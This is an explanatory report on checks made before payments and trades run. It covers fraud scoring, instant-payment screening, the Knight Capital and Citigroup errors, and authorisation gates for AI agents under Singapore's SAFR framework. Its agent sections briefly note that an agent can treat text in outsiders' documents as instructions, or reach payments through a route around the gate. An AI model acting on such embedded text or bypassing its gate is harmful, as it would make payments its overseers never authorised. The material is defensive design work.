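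Even with a low fraud rate, a provider must give each payment a risk score before exempting it. The score is based on factors such as the customer's past spending and the locations of the payer and payee. The provider cannot use the exemption if it detects unusual behaviour, malware, a known fraud pattern or a payee in a high-risk location. The European Commission calls this analysis "transaction monitoring", though it is part of the check made before a payment is sent.

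An independent auditor must examine the method, the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The provider must use an external auditor in the first year and at least once every three years after that. Auditing the model matters because a provider whose customers attract little fraud could meet the fraud limits even with a poor risk score. SR 26-2 sets no comparable timetable or performance limit for American banks.

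A card payment usually involves two providers, one for the customer and one for the shop. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, because it isn't expected to know the other provider's rate.

The exemption remains in force, but the EU is replacing the directive it rests on with a third Payment Services Directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The chair of the European Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Parliament had still not voted on the package as of 19 November, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

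Most of the package would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and mandatory payee verification after 27 months, according to PwC Legal (2026). If it entered into force in January 2027, those dates would be October 2028 and April 2029. The Paypers reports that the EBA's new technical standards would follow within 12 months of publication. The current table is part of the existing standards, so its rates and amounts may change.

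### Ten seconds to decide

Euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments in euros since October 2025. The money must be available in the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. Those ten seconds must cover the remaining checks at the payer's bank, the transfer itself and processing at the payee's bank. The payee-name check happens before the customer authorises the payment, so it doesn't count towards the limit.

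An analyst cannot telephone the customer within ten seconds, so the bank cannot hold these payments for review and must go back to the single threshold of about 0.5%. With the costs in the example, payments with a fraud risk between 0.31% and 0.5% now go through without review. Those between 0.5% and 1.2% are refused, though analysts would have released nearly all of them. The bank therefore lets through more fraud and refuses more legitimate payments, even with the same model.

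Customers can ask their bank to set a limit on instant payments, either per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any order that exceeds it. The limit can cap the losses from a stolen phone if the thief can't change it. It is less effective when a fraudster is on the phone with the victim, because customers can change the limit at any time before placing an order, and the fraudster can tell the victim to raise it.

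The speed of instant payments has changed sanctions screening more than any other check. Before the Regulation, many banks screened both parties to every transfer. According to the Regulation, this flagged a very high number of payments, most of them wrongly. Banks could not review the flagged payments within the time limit for instant payments, so they rejected them.

Since 9 January 2025, banks that offer instant payments in euros must screen their customers against EU asset freezes at least once a day, and immediately after any change to them. They must not repeat that check while carrying out an instant payment. This ban on repeat checks covers only EU asset freezes and the related prohibitions on making funds available to listed people. Banks may still take other steps during a payment to comply with, for example, anti-money-laundering law or American sanctions.

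The new approach works if both banks screen their customers properly, since the payer is one bank's customer and the payee is the other's. The law firm HFW writes that, in theory, daily screening should fully make up for the missing payment checks. But dropping those checks removes a second chance to catch errors. Suppose each bank's screening misses 2% of listed people. If both banks checked the payee independently, they would both miss a listed payee only 0.04% of the time, compared with 2% if only the payee's bank checks. The real difference is probably smaller, because banks often buy similar software and make the same mistakes. HFW adds that a bank that breached an asset freeze because it couldn't screen the payment might argue that it did not know.

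The United Kingdom, by contrast, now gives banks more time to investigate suspected fraud. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank may delay certain domestic sterling payments until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay, unless the law prevents this, and cover any resulting interest or charges.

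This lets a British bank hold a payment to the builder while an analyst investigates. Under the cost formula, a 1% risk of fraud on a £2,000 payment easily justifies a review, but the bank might struggle to call that risk "reasonable grounds" for a delay. It could use the score to decide which payments to look at first, and delay only those where an analyst finds something more specific, such as a payee account that other victims have reported.

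### Screening against part of the list at Starling Bank

In September 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling Bank about £29 million, partly for faulty sanctions screening. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the bank's automated system had checked individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list. A configuration error dating from July 2017 had limited the check to listed people with UK citizenship or residence. Starling discovered the error in January 2023 and found that at least one listed person had opened an account.

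A validator who tested the matching method on those 39 names might have found nothing wrong. A better test would have used ten fictional customers with names drawn at random from all 3,088 on the list. Starling should have received ten alerts, but most likely it would have received none. The bank had no formal method for testing its screening and no record of having tested it.

The number of alerts could also have exposed the problem, but nobody was tracking it. Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. After Starling corrected the configuration, it screened 3.5 million customers in two weeks and received about 48,000 alerts.

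The FCA had also warned Starling in March 2021 that it was screening customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to the UK, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a listed person who had moved to the UK without the authorities' knowledge, but gave the FCA little explanation for doing so.

The FCA also found that Starling screened existing customers only once every 14 days, a schedule left over from when it was smaller, and screened new customers only after they had joined. It did not screen all its international payments, and it screened the others with a tool built for screening customers. When the bank later reviewed 3,988,143 payments, it received 795,712 alerts, roughly one for every five payments, and took about 16 months to finish. The review included extra targeted searches, so normal screening might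 produce fewer alerts. Even so, the results may help explain why EU lawmakers thought that banks could not check each alert within ten seconds.

The fine also covered a separate failure, in which Starling opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed not to. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised. It now screens customers daily and tests the configuration regularly.

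A similar error at a euro-area bank could be harder to catch from outside. If that bank failed to recognise a listed customer, other banks would not be allowed to run their own EU asset-freeze check on that customer during an instant payment. The bank's own daily screening would repeat the same incomplete search.

### Payments that pass every gate

A fraudster posing as a builder can pass all of these checks if the customer believes him. The payee-name check finds a match if his account is in his own name, and the fraud score might be only 0.30.

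This kind of deception, in which customers are tricked into authorising the payment themselves, now accounts for about 70% of credit-transfer fraud in Europe, according to an estimate by the payments consultant Karl Illing reported in The Paypers. He also says that card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it. Providers choose which payments to exempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authentication, but it fits his argument that criminals have found ways around authentication instead of breaking it.

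The payee's bank may have better evidence than the payer's. It can see, for instance, that the builder's account opened last week and has already received money from nineteen strangers. Under the PSR, both banks would have to monitor payments in real time, and all payment providers would have to join arrangements to share information about suspected fraud.

A payment gate can also miss honest mistakes. If the customer types $8,400 instead of $4,800, the payment is still below her $10,000 limit and goes to the right person. If a company's staff enter the same invoice twice, a second approver may approve it twice. The gate usually has no record of what the customer owes, so it can't detect that the amount is wrong. An AI agent acting for the customer could make the same mistakes, and the bank would also have to establish what she had authorised the agent to do.

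The PSR would give some deceived customers a right to a refund if they report the fraud promptly to their bank and the police and were not grossly negligent. Legal 500 notes that this right applies when the fraudster impersonates the customer's own payment provider, so it would not help someone who paid a fake builder.

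## How orders are checked before they reach the market

A trader can mistype an amount, as a bank customer can, but the trader's error can be far larger and can move the prices other investors pay. Lawmakers have therefore been more explicit about authorisation before execution in trading than in payments. One US rule and one EU regulation together name most of the checks an order must pass, while the checks on payments are spread across various laws.

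Banks check orders before they reach the market partly because trading is fast. The FCA notes that fast, complex markets can turn manageable errors into significant events if firms lack proper controls. Orders are also easier to write rules for than most of what a bank does, because each order is a message with a few standard fields, such as the share, the price and the quantity. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a messaging standard that trading firms share, includes codes for the price and value checks that EU law requires.

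### Rule 15c3-5 in the United States

American banks usually trade shares through a subsidiary registered as a broker-dealer. Before 2010, some broker-dealers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker-dealer's identity without passing them through its systems. The exchange did not know who the customer was, and possibly nobody had checked the order. Lawyers called this practice "naked access". WilmerHale's memo *A Return to Modesty* (2010) describes the rule that ended it.

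The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), applies to every broker-dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. It covers trades for customers and trades with the firm's own money.

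The broker-dealer must have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, meaning those with an inappropriate price or size and those that look like duplicates. The SEC lets each firm set its own limits.

These controls must be under the broker-dealer's direct and exclusive control, so a hedge fund that trades through a bank cannot run its own credit check. As a narrow exception, SEC staff let a broker assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, if the customer is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account, according to the National Law Review. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

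### RTS 6 in the EU and SS5/18 in the UK

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. It binds firms that use algorithms to trade, including banks, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The article *Pre-trade controls on order entry* requires firms to set maximum order values and volumes and to use price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range. Firms must also limit how many messages they send, so that they can't flood an exchange with orders and cancellations. If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

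A firm also needs a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The function can't reverse completed trades. Every year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, its governance and its compliance with the law, and senior management must approve the resulting report.

In the UK, the PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18, 2018) sets out how firms should approve, test, list and control their algorithms. It also covers some trading in unregulated instruments, such as spot foreign exchange (currency for almost immediate delivery). The PRA regards the limits as reflecting how much risk a firm's governing body will accept, so the trading desk should not set them alone.

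Supervisors have since found that firms have the controls but don't always run them well. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that every firm in a 2025 review had pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined or recorded who owned them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, found that practices varied and were not always robust, so it issued non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones.

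ESMA counts an order as algorithmic if an algorithm sets its price, timing or quantity, even if a trader has to approve it, so firms cannot escape the rules by requiring a trader's approval.

### One order, in sequence

Suppose the hypothetical bank's trading arm has a model that predicts a $50 share will rise. Its algorithm proposes to buy 20,000 shares at $50.20 each, or $1,004,000 in total. With invented limits, the checks might go as follows:

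| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approved shares only | On the approved list | Pass |
| Price collar | $48.50 to $51.50 | $50.20 | Pass |
| Maximum volume | 50,000 shares | 20,000 shares | Pass |
| Maximum value | $2 million | $1.004 million | Pass |
| Message limit | 100 a second | 41st this second | Pass |
| Capital threshold | $500 million for the whole firm | Raises the total from $499.2 million to $500.2 million | Reject |

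The order would take the firm over its limit, even though nothing is wrong with the order itself. Some of the $499.2 million may be orders that have not traded yet, because RTS 6 requires a firm to count each order against its limits as soon as the firm sends it. Otherwise, several orders could pass before any of them was counted and take the firm over its limit, just as the two $4,000 payments each passed a $10,000 daily limit.

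None of these checks uses the model's prediction. An order gets the same result whether it comes from a simple regression, a neural network, an AI agent or a trader typing it in. The bank can therefore replace the model without rewriting the checks. The checks still need good data, because a price collar based on an old share price could block sensible orders and let through bad ones.

### Testing the algorithm

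RTS 6 sets separate rules for the algorithm and for its orders. Under the UK text in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, a firm must establish a method for developing and testing an algorithm before using or substantially updating it. ESMA suggests that firms consider testing again after they retrain a machine learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

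This work is similar to validating the fraud model and has the same limits. Tests might show that the share-price model predicts the direction correctly 53% of the time, which is enough to make money after costs. A software fault could still turn its next order from 20,000 shares into 200,000, and only the volume limit would stop that order.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million.

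Knight's order router received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

The eighth server still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new programme activated the old code on that server. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. But in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares, without retesting Power Peg. As a result, the server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

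In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. While the router was still running, staff trying to find the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight needed a check on what left the router. For each parent order, it could have required that

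shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With that comparison, the router could never have bought more than 500 shares for a customer who wanted 500. Knight also had a price limit of 9.5% either side of the market, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they were received before the market opened and were for the opening auction.

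The other missing check was an automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but it didn't display the limits, raise alerts or stop orders.

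Knight had missed earlier chances to find these weaknesses. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened that morning, and nobody acted on them. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in the first case it brought under Rule 15c3-5.

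### Citigroup's London basket, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order-entry system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the FCA.

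The trader did check the total, using a field that multiplied the number of units by their price. Because a data feed was down, the software had replaced the missing price with −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA found that 65 of them came from hard blocks and the other 646 from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion. This is what happened to the basket:

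| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The $1.4 billion was still 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

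The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. In *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), the German regulator BaFin announced that it had fined a related company €12,975,000. That company had outsourced its trading controls to London but remained responsible for them, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

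### Hard blocks, soft blocks and limits on totals

Citigroup's most serious omission was the lack of a hard block in London on the total value of a basket. London had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, but that would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion. The New York desk had used a hard block on basket totals since 2013. By the time of the error, its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire order. London introduced the same limit 11 days after the error. It also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, but on its own that would still have allowed a basket of $87 billion.

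The hard blocks that did work cancelled only the orders that were over the limit. When 58 orders in a basket are each too large, the whole basket is most likely wrong. But the system let the trader go ahead with the other 291, even though they no longer matched the index the trader wanted to sell.

A hard block has to be set well above the size of normal trades, or it will stop legitimate ones. Even the $4 billion limit would allow an error almost 70 times the size of the intended $58 million trade. Soft blocks can cover orders below the hard limit, because a false alarm takes the trader only a few seconds to dismiss. They work only if the trader reads the warning, which is much less likely when it is one of 711. Citigroup's soft block for baskets above $100 million did trigger, but its message gave no value for the basket because of the missing data. A safer system would reject any order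 whose total value it couldn't calculate.

The trader can't override a hard block, but RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk-management function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. The block then works much like the second approval for a large payment.

Banks also need to keep their limits up to date. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. The firm raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. At 5%, the system would have suspended more orders and sold less.

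### Where in the system to put a check

Knight and Citigroup needed checks in different places. Knight's router created the error just before the orders reached the market, so earlier checks could not have caught it. At Citigroup, the error was visible when the trader entered the basket, but the algorithm then cut the basket into small pieces that might each have looked ordinary. A firm therefore needs to check the whole instruction before any software splits it, and then check that the pieces leaving the firm add up to no more than the original.

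The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second, manage volatility and run their own pre-trade controls. But an exchange can check only the orders it receives, and rejecting an order can cause problems. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part into the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

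Orders can also take a route that avoids a check. In 2022, Citigroup's London desk had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have cancelled the whole basket if it had covered orders sent through the algorithms. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following trades through all of them. Following trades through all the systems could have exposed gaps like this one.

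### Where order checks stop

These checks can catch orders with the wrong size, price or frequency, but a bad strategy can pass them all. Suppose a flawed algorithm repeatedly buys 1,000 shares at $50.02 and sells them at $50.00. It loses $20 each time, so doing this 500 times an hour loses $10,000 an hour. Each order is small and close to the market price, and the firm's position keeps returning to zero, so the capital threshold may never stop it. A limit on losses would eventually stop it, and Knight had one for certain strategies in one trading group. But a good strategy can also lose money, so reaching the limit would not prove that this one was flawed.

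Market manipulation can also pass these checks. A trader who wants to sell might place forty orders to buy 500 shares each, intending to cancel them all. Other investors see what looks like strong demand and pay more. She then sells her shares and cancels the orders. No single order breaks a limit. The evidence is in the pattern of orders and her intent, so firms look for manipulation with trade surveillance, which is similar to transaction monitoring.

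A firm's surveillance can fail separately from its order checks. The FCA fined the same Citigroup firm £12.6 million in a separate case for gaps in its surveillance. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that some firms in the 2025 review had not kept their surveillance systems up to date, and that their simulation tests tended to focus more on whether algorithms worked properly than on whether they might behave abusively.

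The law's detailed list of checks also applies only to trading. If the hypothetical bank let an AI agent buy shares, it could apply its existing limits on price, size and total exposure to the agent's orders. But it would have to work out for itself most of the limits on other actions, such as releasing held payments or changing a customer's address.

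## How an AI agent's actions are authorised

Before a bank can let an AI agent pay suppliers or release held payments, it has to set its own limits and build an authorisation gate that applies them. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for such a gate. "Runtime" means when software is operating, rather than being designed or tested.

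### Why a login and a role are too coarse

Banks usually control what employees can do through a login, which identifies the employee, and a role, which lists the functions the employee may use. Suppose the hypothetical bank's London office uses an agent to pay its suppliers and gives it the same role as an accounts clerk. The role lets the clerk view invoices, add suppliers and create payments. The agent can therefore add suppliers, although it only needs to pay invoices that staff have already approved.

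The clerk's extra powers do little harm, because she knows what her job involves and can pay only perhaps 60 invoices a day. An agent could create thousands of payments before anyone noticed a mistake. It also reads documents that outsiders wrote, and a language model can wrongly treat text in them as an instruction. The role does not prevent this, because it permits a payment whether the account number came from an approved invoice or an unexpected email.

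Other common security tools are not enough to authorise an agent's actions. The consultancy Deloitte points out that access controls protect the entry points to software but don't account for what an agent is trying to do. Filters on a language model's text don't govern its actions, and logs reveal problems only after the agent has acted.

Letting the agent use the clerk's login would be even worse. The bank's records would show the agent's payments as hers, and the bank could not cut off the agent without locking her out as well.

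Banks can define narrower roles, and many already attach payment limits to them. A mandate is more specific because it ties authority to one agent, one task and one period. Fund managers have long worked under mandates that state what they may buy for a client. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes the former head of MAS comparing AI agents with portfolio managers: "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?"

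The London office's mandate for its invoice agent might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Content |
|---|---|
| Acts for | London office |
| May | Pay approved invoices from existing suppliers |
| May not | Add suppliers or change their bank details |
| Limit | £10,000 for each payment |
| Pays from | One named sterling account |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027 |
| Granted by | Head of procurement |

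### From a proposal to a payment

When an agent tries to pay a £9,500 invoice from a printing company, the gate first checks which agent is making the request. Each agent needs its own credential, such as a cryptographic key, which the gate compares with the bank's register of agents. This check can reveal, for example, that somebody has installed version 4 of the agent since the bank tested version 3, but not whether a registered agent is behaving sensibly.

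The gate then looks up the mandate. It should use the bank's own records, because the agent's copy could be out of date. For example, the head of procurement might have revoked the mandate that morning.

The agent has to submit its proposal in a structured form, with separate fields for the action, invoice number, supplier, account, amount and reason. This lets ordinary software check an amount of 9,500 against a limit of 10,000, which it couldn't do reliably if the agent just wrote "I'll settle what we owe the printers".

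The gate then checks the proposal against the bank's policies and the current facts. The policies include the mandate and any rules that apply to every payment, such as sanctions screening. The facts include whether the invoice is still unpaid and how much the agent has already spent that day. The gate can then allow the payment, refuse it or escalate it to a person.

The verdict should apply only to the exact proposal that the gate checked. If the agent changes the amount or account number afterwards, the approval should become void, as an authentication code does under EU payment rules.

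The bank also has to make sure the agent can't pay anyone by another route. The agent should not hold a password for the payment system, and the gate can instead pass each approved proposal to a separate program that makes the payment. If the agent can also reach the payment system through an old test account, it can avoid the gate. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2022, when its hard block on order size didn't cover orders that went through its trading algorithms.

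Finally, the bank records the proposal, the facts and rules used to judge it, the verdict and the result. It should record refusals too. The bank loses no money on a refused payment, but eleven refusals in a minute suggest that something went wrong before the proposals reached the authorisation check.

### Twelve payments of £9,500

Suppose a fault in the software that imports invoices copies the printing company's file, so the accounts system holds the same approved invoice twelve times. The agent proposes twelve payments of £9,500, or £114,000 in all. Each is below the £10,000 limit, so a gate that applied only the mandate above would allow all twelve.

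The bank needs conditions that take earlier payments into account. Let *a* be the amount of the proposed payment and *T* the total that the agent has already sent or reserved that day. The gate could allow the payment only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is registered and its mandate is in force.
2. The mandate covers this type of action and this account.
3. *a* ≤ £10,000.
4. *T* + *a* ≤ £30,000.
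5. The accounts system lists the invoice as approved and unpaid, with the same supplier, account and amount.
6. The bank has not already sent or started a payment for the same supplier and invoice number.

The gate rejects a payment that meets only five of the conditions. It doesn't add the conditions up into a score, so a payment to a trusted supplier still fails if it exceeds a limit.

Condition 5 doesn't help with the duplicated file, because the accounts system lists all twelve copies as approved. Conditions 4 and 6 each stop the run at a different point:

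| Limits and checks in force | Payments sent | Total sent | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 for each payment | 12 | £114,000 | £104,500 |
| The same, plus the daily total | 3 | £28,500 | £19,000 |
| The same, plus the duplicate check | 1 | £9,500 | £0 |

The daily total is the cruder of the two because it lets two wrong payments through and resets at midnight. If nobody looked at the refusals, the agent could pay three more copies each day and finish the whole run on the fourth day. A bank can prevent this by suspending the mandate after a breach until a designated employee restores it, much as EU law requires for a trading algorithm that repeats itself too often. A higher daily limit of £120,000 would have let the whole run through on the first day.

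The duplicate check is more precise but easier to defeat. If the import software gave each copy a new invoice number, condition 6 would find no duplicates and only the daily total would stop the run. The bank could also look for payments of the same amount to the same supplier, but that would also flag legitimate payments to a cleaning company that bills £9,500 every week. It makes sense for the bank to refuse exact duplicates and escalate near duplicates.

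### Singapore's SAFR framework

MAS developed SAFR with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes three gaps in existing controls that they were responding to. First, model-risk management checks a system before the bank uses it and audit checks it afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment of action. Second, when an agent refers something to a person, it often sends only an alert, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Third, each institution has built its own safeguards, which don't work with other institutions' safeguards.

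Under SAFR, an agent's proposal takes the form of a "governance envelope", a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the four components that handle it. The last column applies them to the duplicated invoice:

| Component | Function | Invoice example |
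|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check | Finds the invoice agent in the register |
| Controls repository | Holds the institution's rules, drawn from its policies, regulation, product rules and users' mandates | Supplies the six conditions |
| Disposition engine | Applies the rules and reaches a verdict | Allows the first payment and refuses the second |
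| Audit log | Keeps a record that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed | Records all twelve proposals |

The disposition engine has four verdicts: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. "Observe" lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. As a detective control, it would suit an agent that files internal documents, where staff can undo a mistake. It would suit instant payments much less well, because the money would be gone before anyone read the flag.

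Boksic, who writes for a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between programs, says an institution should choose among the verdicts by considering whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. Each institution has to set its own thresholds. The second £9,500 payment is small by a bank's standards and affects no customer, but it is hard to reverse, and the agent does not usually pay the same supplier twice in a minute. A bank could reasonably escalate it for those two reasons, even without a duplicate check.

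SAFR divides the rules in the repository into generic controls and controls specific to AI. Generic controls, such as exposure limits, give a definite yes or no. AI-specific controls, such as a check on the quality of the agent's evidence, are often probabilistic, so they bring back some of the uncertainty about the agent that the gate removes. If a bank uses a statistical model for these controls, the gate itself contains a model, and the bank has to validate it and choose a threshold for it.

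The audit log must contain the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the verdict and the reason for it, and the time taken at each stage. It must also be independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe the events, so the firm cannot rely on the agent's own account. But even a complete log of separate actions may not explain a decision. The Paypers gives the example of an agent that flags a customer for further checks. The firm has to show which data the agent used and how it resolved conflicts in the data, which requires linking the records of each action in the task.

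A bank can introduce the framework in two ways. With native integration, developers build the agent to produce an envelope before each action. With a gateway, the bank intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other software. A gateway is easier to add to an agent bought from a vendor, and the agent can't bypass it if all its requests have to go through it. But an intercepted request, such as one to pay £9,500, may not include the agent's reason, so the bank would have less evidence to check.

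#### Examples and legal status

Fintech News Singapore reports that the white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its subsidiary Bank of Singapore. The examples fall into three areas. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within a mandate. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments. In client engagement, they draft material that staff can use with clients, within approved limits on content.

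These examples show that companies can apply the framework to different tasks. They are weaker evidence that it prevents losses, because nearly all of them come from the companies that helped write the framework. In two of the three areas, the agents produce documents and don't move money. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* cites an executive at Fenergo, a compliance software company, who said many banks were still testing AI in controlled environments.

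SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what future guidance might contain, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). A Singaporean bank that ignores it breaks no rule. PYMNTS makes SAFR sound more official by describing MAS as "asking" banks to make these checks. MAS's proposed guidelines on AI risk management are a separate document, and MAS told Parliament on 5 August that they would set general principles rather than fixed technical rules.

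Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) nonetheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It argues that MAS's earlier AI frameworks, starting with principles on fairness and accountability in 2018, also began as voluntary documents and now shape MAS's conversations with firms. The advice rests on a prediction, but MAS has continued to promote SAFR. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released open-source software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with. In November, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and the chair of MAS, named safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for finance (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

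In the United States, vendors are supplying similar controls. PYMNTS reports that in May 2026 Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched agentOS, a product that lets a bank run agents with kill switches, human approval and audit trails. Six banks helped build it, and two institutions were using a test version in August.

### Why the gate is outside the model

A gate that compares each payment with a £10,000 limit in ordinary code always gives the same answer for the same payment. Writing "never pay more than £10,000" in the agent's prompt only makes a breach unlikely, because a language model processes the prompt together with everything else it reads, including the invoices, and its output is partly random. If the agent failed to follow the instruction for one in every 1,000 invoices above £10,000, and the office received 20 such invoices each working day, the agent would make an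 unauthorised payment about once every ten weeks.

The gate is also much easier to test. A validator can propose payments of £10,000.00 and £10,000.01 and check whether the gate treats them differently, whereas the agent has too many possible paths to test. As with the checks on trading orders, the bank can also replace the language model without rewriting the limits.

*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) extends the argument to agents in financial markets. It starts from the premise that an agent can write something relevant, fluent and correct and still have no authority to act on it. For example, an agent might correctly report that a client's portfolio holds more technology shares than the client wanted, but have permission only to tell an adviser, not to recommend a sale to the client or sell the shares.

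The paper proposes SAGE-Fin, a system that treats saying something, recommending it and carrying it out as separate steps that each need authority. Before it authorises a step, it brings together five things, which are roughly the type of proposal, the institution's supporting evidence along with any outstanding requirements, the exact text or order, the current state of affairs, and a receipt for the software connection that would deliver the result. An approval to show a recommendation to an adviser therefore can't be used to place the order.

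SAGE-Fin does not decide whether a trading strategy is profitable, and a gate for invoices has a similar limit. If a printing company billed for roof repairs, none of the six conditions would catch it, but the agent might. The agent's own checks are therefore still useful, and a bank would lose some of them by telling the agent to leave all judgement to the gate.

The case for an outside gate also depends on where the gate gets its facts. A gate that relies on the agent's answers is only partly outside the model. If it uses the agent's answer on whether the invoice is unpaid, and the agent has misread the file, the gate will repeat the mistake.

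### What the gate can miss

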